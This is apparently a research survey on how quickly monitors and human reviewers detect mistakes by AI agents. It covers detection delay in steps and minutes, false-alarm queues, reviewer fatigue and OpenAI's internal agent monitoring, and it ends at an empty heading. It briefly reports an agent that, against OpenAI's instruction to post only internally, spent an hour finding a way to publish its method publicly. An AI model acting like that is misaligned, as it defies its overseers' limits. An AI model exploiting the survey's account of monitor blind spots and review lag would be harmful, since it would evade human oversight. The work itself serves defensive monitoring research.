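AgentForesight usually raises its alarm late or not at all, and raises it at the decisive step in only 31% of failures. Whether it outperforms DeepSeek-V4-Pro depends on how much delay is acceptable. If an alarm must come at the decisive step and report that step correctly, F1 is 0.35 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.32 for AgentForesight. Allowing one step of delay raises F1 to 0.44 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.55 for AgentForesight.

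However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and AgentForesight were compared at different false-alarm rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro interrupts 43% of successful runs, and the theory predicts that such a loose limit will make a monitor faster. AgentForesight is about a step slower but raises about one-eighteenth as many false alarms. Its 2.4% rate would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers measured it on successful runs that they had filtered for doubtful steps.

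The general models' early alarms often flag harmless steps. In one mathematics run, the decisive error came at step 6. GPT-4.1 flagged a tool call at step 3 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged the tool's result at step 4, when the agents could still have reached the right answer. AgentForesight correctly reported step 6. If the run had 16 steps, about the average for these tasks, the lead would be 0.81 for an alarm at step 3, 0.75 at step 4 and 0.63 at step 6. The only correct auditor would therefore rank last by lead, and all three would tie on recall because each raised an alarm in a failed run.

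Reporting the right step matters most when the operator can undo the agent's work. The researchers rolled the failed runs back to just before the reported step and had the responsible agent redo it with the auditor's diagnosis. The agents then solved 107 of the 163 tasks with AgentForesight as the auditor, 98 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 with GPT-4.1. An alarm that comes a few steps late does little harm here, since the rollback removes those steps. The recovery rates are probably inflated, because most of the failures come from tasks the agents had already solved before the researchers injected an error. The researchers also didn't compare these results with simply having the agents try again.

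### How far labellers agree

As with hallucinations, small differences in delay are meaningful only if annotators agree on the onset. For Who&When, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled these by discussion, and the paper notes that the severity of a mistake is sometimes subjective. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also notes that such labels are often ambiguous.

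*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which describes another collection of failed runs, reports how closely annotators agreed before discussing their answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for which part of the system was responsible for the failure and 0.64 for which step was.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more disagreement. Three experts independently marked every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs by Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the task in code. The researchers argue that both can be right, because a task often has several reasonable routes.

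The labels in AFTraj-2K can also be off by a step. AgentForesight reported a different step from the label in 28 of the failures it caught, and in 21 of these the two were one step apart. In one such run, the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The manager answered "Yes" without evidence at step 1 and repeated the answer at step 2. The label gives step 2, but AgentForesight reported step 1, which fits the definition better because it is the earlier mistake.

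A one-step difference in delay can be real for injected failures, since their onset is known, but for natural failures it may reflect only the choice of onset label. Evaluators should therefore report the two groups separately. They could also keep all the annotators' labels and report a range of delays. If three annotators place the onset at steps 4, 6 and 9, an alarm at step 7 is three steps late by the first label, one step late by the second and two steps early by the third.

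## Delay counted in steps and in minutes

The delays given so far for monitors that watch single runs are in steps or tokens. Human response time is measured in minutes, and the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. At one action per second, an alarm that comes 20 steps late is 20 seconds late. If each action takes three minutes because a person has to approve it, the same alarm is an hour late.

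The pace of an agent's actions can also determine whether a monitor raises an alarm at all. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent with nine different gaps between actions, from zero to ten minutes. The runs had 25 to 59 actions each and came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. The actions and their results were the same in every replay.

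### A monitor with a half-life in seconds

Modgil's monitor keeps a score between 0 and 1, called frustration. Eight fixed rules change the score according to the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result, though about half of all actions match no rule. Between actions, the score decays towards a resting level of 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every action where the score is 0.7 or more.

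In an earlier study, the same monitor had alarmed almost constantly. Modgil then found that the replay software had told the monitor that no time passed between actions, so the score had never decayed. The new replays put the time back in:

| Seconds between actions | Runs with an alarm (of 20) | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
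| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

At intervals of up to one second, the score never fell back below the threshold after crossing it. At 60 seconds, the monitor raised a single alarm in all 20 runs.

The decay formula explains the difference. If the score is s and nothing happens for Δ seconds, it becomes

0.1 + (s − 0.1) · 2^(−Δ/150).

When the score is at the threshold, 0.6 above its resting level, a one-second gap between actions lowers it by about 0.003 and a 60-second gap lowers it by 0.145. Each of the agent's actions raised the score by an average of only 0.015 to 0.036, depending on the run. That is more than enough to keep the score up at one action per second, but far too little at one per minute. The half-life spans 150 actions at the faster pace and two and a half at the slower one.

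Setting the average gain r equal to the loss gives the interval at which the monitor should switch from constant alarms to silence:

Δ* = −(150 / ln 2) · ln(1 − r/0.6).

The predicted delay for these runs is between 5.6 and 13.4 seconds. This is the right order of magnitude, but the prediction fell within the observed range in only 8 of the 20 runs. The formula uses an average, and the events that raise the score come in bursts.

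Modgil got the same pattern from a much simpler monitor, which adds 0.15 to a total whenever an action produces an error and lets the total decay towards zero with the same half-life. It raised an alarm in all 20 runs with no time between actions and in none with 60 seconds or more between them. At 60 seconds, the total loses 24% between actions, so even an agent that made an error at every action could only raise it to 0.15/0.242, or 0.62, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.7. The total cannot reach the threshold at intervals longer than about 52 seconds.

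A CUSUM on the same errors gave identical alarms at all nine speeds because its formula doesn't include time. Each error adds 1 to the total, and each action subtracts an allowance of 0.1.

However, identical alarms are not necessarily good ones. The CUSUM raised 26 alarms, apparently the median per run, so it too raised an alarm at most actions. Errors followed 9% to 64% of the agent's actions, so with an allowance of 0.1 its running total rose in most runs. Failing tests are a normal part of debugging, so a useful allowance would have to be higher than the error rate of healthy runs.

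Modgil also tried an alarm that goes off only when the frustration score rises past 0.7, and not again until the score has dropped below 0.5. With gaps of up to one second, it went off once per run, which spares the reviewer the repeats. The first alarm comes at the same action as before, so the detection delay is unchanged. This alarm solves only the problem of constant alarms, although Modgil concludes that it avoids the problem at every pace. With gaps of 60 seconds or more, it stays silent, just as the original does.

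None of the alarms reliably matched the moments when people chose to intervene. On the one run with human labels, four alarms based on changes in the score matched the annotators' choices in two of nine cases. Both matches came from an alarm that went off so often that it would have matched some choices by chance. The three annotators also hardly agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.047. With so little agreement and only one run, the comparison is weak evidence about the alarms' timing.

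### How fast agents act

The recorded runs had no timestamps, so Modgil timed five other debugging runs by gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Across 65 intervals, the median was 1.53 seconds per action. Nine in ten intervals were no longer than 2.33 seconds, and the longest, a full run of a slow test suite, was 15.87 seconds.

At this pace, the frustration monitor alarms constantly. In 19 of 20 replays that used the measured intervals in their real order, the score crossed the threshold once and stayed above it. A score of 1 takes about 88 seconds without new events to fall below 0.7, and even the longest interval was too short for that.

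The paper's first version concluded that real autonomous coding happens at this pace. In the second version, Modgil limited the claim to the model, software and session lengths tested. A companion study had found that a commercial agent system with more capable models acted more slowly. Its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence for the score to reach its maximum. The tasks and the model's developer also differed, so the comparison does not show what caused the slower pace. The figure of 1.53 seconds is best taken as an example of a fast agent.

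Measuring the pace also requires a complete log. A logging tool that Modgil released for Claude Code at first recorded only successful tool calls. Such a log makes the agent look slower than it is, because each missing call merges two intervals into one. It also leaves out the errors that a monitor like the CUSUM counts.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use and reports the delay in minutes. Tarre (2026) described the system as of March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The system missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

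Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations, many of them OpenAI's deliberate tests, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. These alerts led people to review at most about one run in 10,000. No conversation outside the tests triggered an alert of the highest severity.

The number of problems the monitor missed is harder to determine. According to Tarre, it flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the share of misses in ordinary traffic.

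At 1.53 seconds per action, an agent can take about 1,180 actions in 30 minutes. The actual number would be somewhat lower, because occasional slow steps raise the average interval above the median. At one action per minute, the agent would take 30. The session under review has already ended, so the agent could take these actions in later sessions, perhaps repeating the error, before anyone learns of it.

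The 30 minutes also start when the session ends, not when the error occurs. This makes little difference for a 40-action run at the measured pace, which takes about a minute. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work for hours, days or even weeks. If such a model went wrong in the first hour of a week-long run, a review within 30 minutes of completion could still come almost seven days after the error.

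For this model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the run as it happens. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The company tested it by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and the published results cover which actions the safeguards caught but not how soon they caught them.

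In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a broader system that measures delay from a different starting point. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The clock starts when the system surfaces the activity, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

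The earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set level of capability, and for all tool use by its then unreleased model Astra. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored models' computation.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Each layer can filter out false alarms before they reach people, but also takes time.

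### From the onset to the response

OpenAI's figures cover different parts of the same wait:

| Part of the wait | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset until the clock starts | The rest of the session | However long the system takes to surface the activity |
| Clock starts until review or alert | Up to 30 minutes | 30 minutes, as a target |
| Alert until a decision | No limit reported | 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, then a pause |

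Neither system measures delay from when an error begins. An alert sent 20 minutes after the classifiers flagged an error would still meet the August target, even if they had missed the error for a day.

Suppose a monitor detects an error d steps after its onset, the agent takes one action every Δ seconds, and someone stops the agent R seconds after detection. If the agent keeps working throughout, it takes d + R/Δ actions after the onset, over d·Δ + R seconds. Let d be 9 steps, as in the earlier example with half a nat of evidence per step, and let R be 60 minutes, the sum of the two August limits.

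| Seconds per action | At detection, the agent | Actions after the onset | Time after the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | keeps working | about 2,360 | 60 minutes |
| 1.53 | pauses | 9 | 14 seconds |
| 60 | keeps working | 69 | 69 minutes |
| 60 | pauses | 9 | 9 minutes |

If the fast agent keeps working until someone answers the alert, a better detector hardly helps, because cutting d from 9 steps to 4 saves eight seconds out of an hour. Shortening the human response helps much more, as does having the monitor pause the agent automatically, which OpenAI's July monitor can do. With automatic pausing, nearly all of the remaining damage depends on d, so a difference of five steps matters again. However, the agent then sits idle after every false alarm until someone answers, which may take longer if alerts are queued.

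### Which clock suits which harm

Steps are the better unit when each action adds to the damage, such as when an agent builds on a wrong figure or is stuck in a loop. In both cases, the damage stops growing when the agent pauses.

Minutes are the better unit when the damage grows without any further action. In one case from OpenAI's July account, an agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it also posted its method to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The agent needed only one action to publish the method, and pausing it afterwards would not have stopped contestants who had read the post from using it. The agent had spent about an hour finding a way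 to post, so a monitor that read the run live might have stopped it in time, but a review after the session could not have.

Measuring delay in steps or minutes does not suit a single irreversible action, which needs to be checked before it happens. Tarre reports that OpenAI thinks making its monitor faster could lead to such checks.

Some rules need a clock even though the agent works in steps. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on monitors that enforce rules during a run, notes that a rule limiting how old information can be, in seconds or minutes, requires timestamps. A share price that an agent looked up ten steps ago is 15 seconds old at the measured pace and ten minutes old at one action per minute. A monitor that updates only after each step also needs a time limit, because it cannot detect a tool call that never returns.

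When one monitor's delay is fixed in steps and another's in minutes, which one is faster can depend on how long the agent takes per action. Suppose a CUSUM raises an alarm 20 steps after an error begins, while a scheduled review every ten minutes finds the error after five minutes on average. At 1.53 seconds per action, the CUSUM takes about 31 seconds and is much faster. At one action per minute, it takes 20 minutes, four times as long as the review. The two are equal at 15 seconds per action.

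The time between false alarms also depends on the agent's pace. A CUSUM with an average run length of 1,000 steps gives one false alarm about every 17 hours if the agent acts once a minute. At 1.53 seconds per action, it gives one every 25 minutes, although its false-alarm rate per step is the same. A reviewer responsible for a hundred agents at this faster pace would get a false alarm about every 15 seconds.

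## How long people take to notice an agent's mistake

An alert helps only if the person who opens it recognises the mistake. OpenAI's 30-minute limits cover how soon an alert goes out and how soon staff must decide, but a person can spend several minutes reviewing faulty work and still approve it.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks, such as adding up the charges on a member's account. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples or ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

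For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. In the last two, it had a visible failure, and a comment beside the failed checks described the problem.

Participants readily identified the visible failures because they could not hand in code that failed the checks. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was of little use as a warning.

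Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent fixing the code. Because these times cover the whole task, 10.8 minutes is an upper limit on the average delay for the defects they caught.

The average delay for caught defects would be a poor summary of this experiment. More than half of the silent defects were still in the code at the end, so the median delay is longer than the task. The caught defects were also the easier ones. Nine of the 28 caught defects came from the task about charges, where 75% of participants fixed the defect, and only one came from a task about class timetables, where 8% did.

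### Why checking did not become noticing

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked more than the automatic checks covered, but much of this extra checking could not have exposed the defect. In the task about charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

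Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far each participant got. Participants were given two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
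| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

People were no more likely to check in the second round, but they recognised and fixed more defects. In five tasks across the two rounds, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. A monitor that showed these participants the same output sooner would not have helped unless it also explained what was wrong.

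More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so these percentages may not carry over to large software projects.

### Faster verdicts, the same number of errors found

A better display might help people notice errors sooner. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser.

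The first study used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right figure.

In the second study, people judged finished runs with one of three new summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer with the list (525 seconds per task compared with 391). The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

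The third study compared the old display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the run. With each display, participants judged four answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to a verdict, errors found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

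The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so recall was the same. Accuracy differed only because participants rejected two correct answers with the old display. With the new display, participants who found an error did so 41 seconds sooner, but those who missed one were more confident, which might make them less likely to look again.

This is direct but weak evidence that speed and correctness do not always change together. The study had only 12 people, and the 95% interval for the effect on time includes no change. The interval for accuracy is also wide, so the new display could have helped or harmed accuracy without the study detecting it.

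Speed and accuracy can also improve together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Measuring only speed or only accuracy would have missed part of this benefit, and would have misrepresented the display's effect in the browser agent case.

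### Who watches an agent while it works

In all of these experiments, people looked at the agent's work because they had been asked to. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about what they do in their own jobs. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They relied on cues such as an unusually long run and did most of their checking afterwards.

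The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers also found it hard to correct an agent midway. One said that redirecting the agent did not work, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An early alarm is less useful to someone who will restart the run anyway, though it still avoids the remaining steps. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft.

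Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from far more users. It covers Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

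Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how often people detect mistakes, because they interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help to continue alone or had changed their minds about the task. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which agents make more mistakes. Without knowing when each mistake began, we cannot tell whether experienced users notice errors sooner.

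A user who looks only when the agent stops can't notice a mistake until the turn ends. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

### Which cases to send to a person

When people cannot watch everything an agent does, the operator has to choose what they see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability. The agents answered questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated their confidence as a percentage. Answers with confidence below a threshold went to a person for review. The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375.

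On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.681, versus 0.601 for GPT-5.4).

The comparison depends partly on which thresholds are available, and an agent that only ever states a few different percentages allows few thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better. But Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed, against 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because the nearest workable threshold for Qwen-3.7-Plus was far stricter than the target required.

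Chatrath and colleagues had no one review these cases and instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases end up correct. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if the figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need at least 81%. In the coding experiment, people fixed 39% of silent defects. That figure is not directly comparable with the assumed 90%, which includes cases the agent had already got right, but it is a reason to measure how well reviewers do before relying on them.

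### How false alarms make real ones wait

The amount of review also determines how long each case waits. Suppose one reviewer handles alerts in the order they arrive and takes five minutes on average, so that the reviewer can clear 12 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate λ per hour, and handling times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution). The average time from an alert's arrival until the reviewer has dealt with it is then

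60 / (12 − λ) minutes.

| Alerts per hour | Average time, varying handling times | Average time, exactly 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

At 11 alerts an hour, the reviewer is idle a twelfth of the time. But the reviewer cannot use that time to work on alerts that have not yet arrived, so a cluster of alerts takes a long time to clear. At 12 or more an hour, the backlog in the first model grows without limit. Real alerts often arrive in bursts, for example after a faulty model update, which makes the waits even longer.

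Real alerts wait in the same queue as false ones. If one of the 11 alerts each hour is real and a stricter threshold halves the ten false ones, six alerts remain and the average time to clear an alert falls from 60 minutes to 10. With half a nat of evidence per step, halving the false-alarm rate adds about 1.4 steps to a CUSUM's delay. For an agent that acts once a minute, the stricter threshold therefore adds less than a minute and a half to detection but cuts the time to clear the alert by 50 minutes. Setting the threshold to make the monitor as fast as possible can make the whole response much slower.

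Pausing the agent at each alarm stops an error from spreading before someone reviews it, but false alarms also pause agents that are working correctly. With ten false alarms an hour and an hour's wait for each, an average of ten such agents would be idle at any time.

The reviewer could also handle urgent alerts first. If the monitor could pick out the one real alert an hour, the reviewer would finish with it in about 10 minutes on average, even at 11 alerts an hour, and with the others in about 65 minutes. This requires the monitor to rank its own alerts well, much as READY's agents had to rank their answers.

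Because cases wait in a queue, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also affects how long review takes. If each agent completed 28 cases an hour and the same reviewer checked the doubtful ones, the average case sent for review would take about 59 minutes with GPT-5.4 and 16 with Sonnet 5.

### Reviewers who tire

The queueing model assumes that the reviewer judges every alert equally carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the number of reviews grows. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A program scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sent the riskiest to this reviewer.

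When the program sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the program had approved some of them itself. These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. Nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers, who also take breaks.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined real code reviews and found that reviewers' approval rate for agent-written code was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes did not get smaller over time, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so neither easier reviews nor general leniency explains the rise. But reviewers may have learned when the agents' work was sound, so the rise alone does not prove that more errors got through.

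Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, which some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also says that people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention.

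Attention may also fade after a few good results. In the 36-person experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the silent defect, participants fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse over the long term, because people who delegate work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and slowing them down at important decisions. Each of these measures takes reviewers' time, so a team already near capacity would also need more people.

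### Adding up a reviewer's judgements

A single judgement by a tired or hurried reviewer is unreliable, but several together can be useful. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) proposes feeding such judgements into CUSUM detectors. A drone visits several regions, and an operator says whether each new set of evidence shows something abnormal. Each answer adds its log-likelihood ratio to a separate CUSUM for that region. The ratio depends on how often the operator says yes when there is an anomaly and when there is none.

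The operator can trade accuracy for speed. With the settings in the paper's simulation, an operator with no prior expectation is right 83% of the time after 10 units of time and 97% after 40. Four yeses in a row at 10 units each reach the alarm threshold of 5 after 40 units of the operator's time, whereas two at 40 units each take 80. Quick judgements save less time than this on average because they are wrong more often. The proposed system chooses how long the operator should spend on each item by weighing accuracy against the delay to the other items waiting. Srivastava and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

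For a coding agent, each judgement could be a reviewer's verdict on one piece of work. Suppose reviewers find 40% of defects and wrongly report one in 5% of sound outputs. Each report of a defect then adds 2.1 nats of evidence that the agent's work has become faulty, while each "looks fine" subtracts only 0.46. If the work becomes and stays faulty, each verdict adds just over half a nat on average, about as much as an observation of a normally distributed signal after a one-sigma shift.

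This calculation assumes that judgements are independent, but one reviewer may overlook the same fault every time. Using different reviewers helps only if some of them can spot the fault. In the timetable task, the agent's code merged classes that ran back to back, and only one participant in 12 fixed the error. With the same 5% rate of false reports, each verdict on such a defect would provide about 0.01 nats of evidence, and a CUSUM would need hundreds of verdicts to raise an alarm. A single test in which one class starts exactly when another ends would expose the fault.

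## When delay and accuracy rank monitors differently

With the new display, reviewers of the browser agent found as many errors as before, but sooner. In several other cases too, which monitor is best depends on whether we score what it catches or how soon.

| Case | Onset | Unit of delay | False-alarm limit | Missed errors | Did accuracy and timeliness agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in streamed text | First labelled token | Tokens | One per 100 faithful tokens | Left out of one average, counted as the tokens remaining in another | No: the fastest detector had the lowest recall |
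| CURA | Not labelled | Steps left in the run | 5%, 10% or 20% of successful runs | Left out of the median lead | Unknown: no measured delay |
| Low-cost surprise monitor | Planted step | Steps | 5% of healthy runs | Counted in recall only | Unknown: AUROC tied, recall differed |
| PrefixGuard | None, only the run's outcome | Share of the run left | 10% of successful runs | Lead of zero | No: on three benchmarks, the monitor with the highest recall alarmed very late |
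| AgentForesight | Planted step, or one chosen by language models | Steps | None (rates from 2% to 86%) | Counted separately | Only if an alarm may come one step late |
| People reviewing a browser agent | Start of the review | Seconds | None | Left out of the average time | Partly: one display was faster, with equal recall |
| Anthropic's declines in quality | Date of the faulty change | Days | Not published | Unknown | Unknown: no accuracy figures |

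Only the studies of streamed text and of AgentForesight compare monitors by their delay from a labelled onset. In both, the ranking can change depending on how misses and late alarms are treated.

### The cost of an error

A simple formula combines recall and delay. Suppose each step of an uncorrected error does harm h, and a missed error costs C in total. If a monitor catches a share r of errors after an average delay of d steps, the average loss per error is

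loss = r·h·d + (1 − r)·C.

Monitor A catches 60% of errors after 4 steps, and monitor B catches 80% after 20 steps. Both raise the same number of false alarms, and each step does 1 unit of harm.

| Cost of a miss | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18.4 | 24 |
| 68 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 42.4 | 36 |

A is better if a miss costs less than 68 units, and B is better if it costs more. Neither A's shorter delay nor B's higher recall settles the choice. In general, the two monitors tie when

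C = h·(r_B·d_B − r_A·d_A) / (r_B − r_A).

Itkin compared hallucination detectors at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The nonlinear classifier was slower than the recurrent network with CUSUM but caught more hallucination onsets. The two are equally good if a miss does as much harm as about 28 tokens of delay. If a miss does more harm than that, the nonlinear classifier is better.

A similar calculation works for lead. On SkillsBench, PCA caught every failed run, but only just before it ended, while PrefixGuard with an unlimited horizon caught 70% with much more of the run still to go. If every alarm stops the run and keeps its result from being used, PCA is better only when using a bad result costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a complete run.

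False alarms add a separate loss, which depends on the ratio of healthy runs to failed ones. If one run in twenty fails, that ratio is 19 to 1. Suppose a false alarm is a loss of 5 units and a miss is a loss of 100. B's advantage of 6.4 units then disappears if its false-alarm rate is about 6.7 percentage points higher than A's.

### Counting a miss as a long delay

A restricted mean delay counts a miss or a very late alarm as a delay equal to a fixed limit, as Mao and colleagues do with their 30-frame cap. With a limit of 40 steps, A averages 18.4 steps and B averages 24, as in the table of losses. Choosing the limit therefore means choosing the loss for a miss. If B's alarms all come at step 20, a limit of 10 steps makes them all count as misses, and B averages 10 steps while A averages 6.4.

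Runs that end early make the calculation less obvious. In the earlier example of five failed runs, three alarms came 2, 4 and 9 steps after the onset, and two runs ended without an alarm after 3 and 10 steps. These runs give four different averages:

| Treatment of the two misses | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.0 |
| Count the steps that remained in the run | 5.6 |
| Estimate the missing delays with Kaplan-Meier, up to step 10 | 6.5 |
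| Count each as 10 steps | 7.0 |

The second average suits an error that stops doing harm when the run ends, such as a loop that wastes computation. The last average suits an error that leaves a wrong result for someone to use, because that result can still do harm even if the run was short. Kaplan-Meier estimates how long the monitor would have taken to detect the error if the runs had continued, so it is a better measure of the monitor's speed than of the damage.

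The evaluator can set any limit in Miyagawa and Ebihara's method. A longer limit cuts off fewer late alarms, but the estimate at long delays depends on the few runs that last that long. They cite a finding that with 30 to 150 sequences, Kaplan-Meier can tolerate up to 90% of the sequences ending before the event, if those endings are spread evenly.

The limit matters less for a monitor that eventually catches almost every change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that, for its detector, stopping at a fixed horizon does not change the scale of the delay, even if the horizon is very long. Very late alarms are rare enough to add little to the average. But monitors of individual agent runs often miss half the errors, so the limit can determine most of their average delay.

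Evaluators can publish S(t), the share of errors still undetected at each delay t, instead of choosing one limit for everyone. If an error does harm h(t) at step t after its onset, the average harm up to the limit is the sum of h(t)·S(t). Readers can choose an h(t) that grows as an error spreads, or one that falls to zero after a few steps. A monitor whose curve is never above another's is at least as good for every such pattern of harm, given equal false alarms. The curves of A and B cross at step 20, which is why their ranking depends on the pattern of harm.

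### Timeliness in other fields

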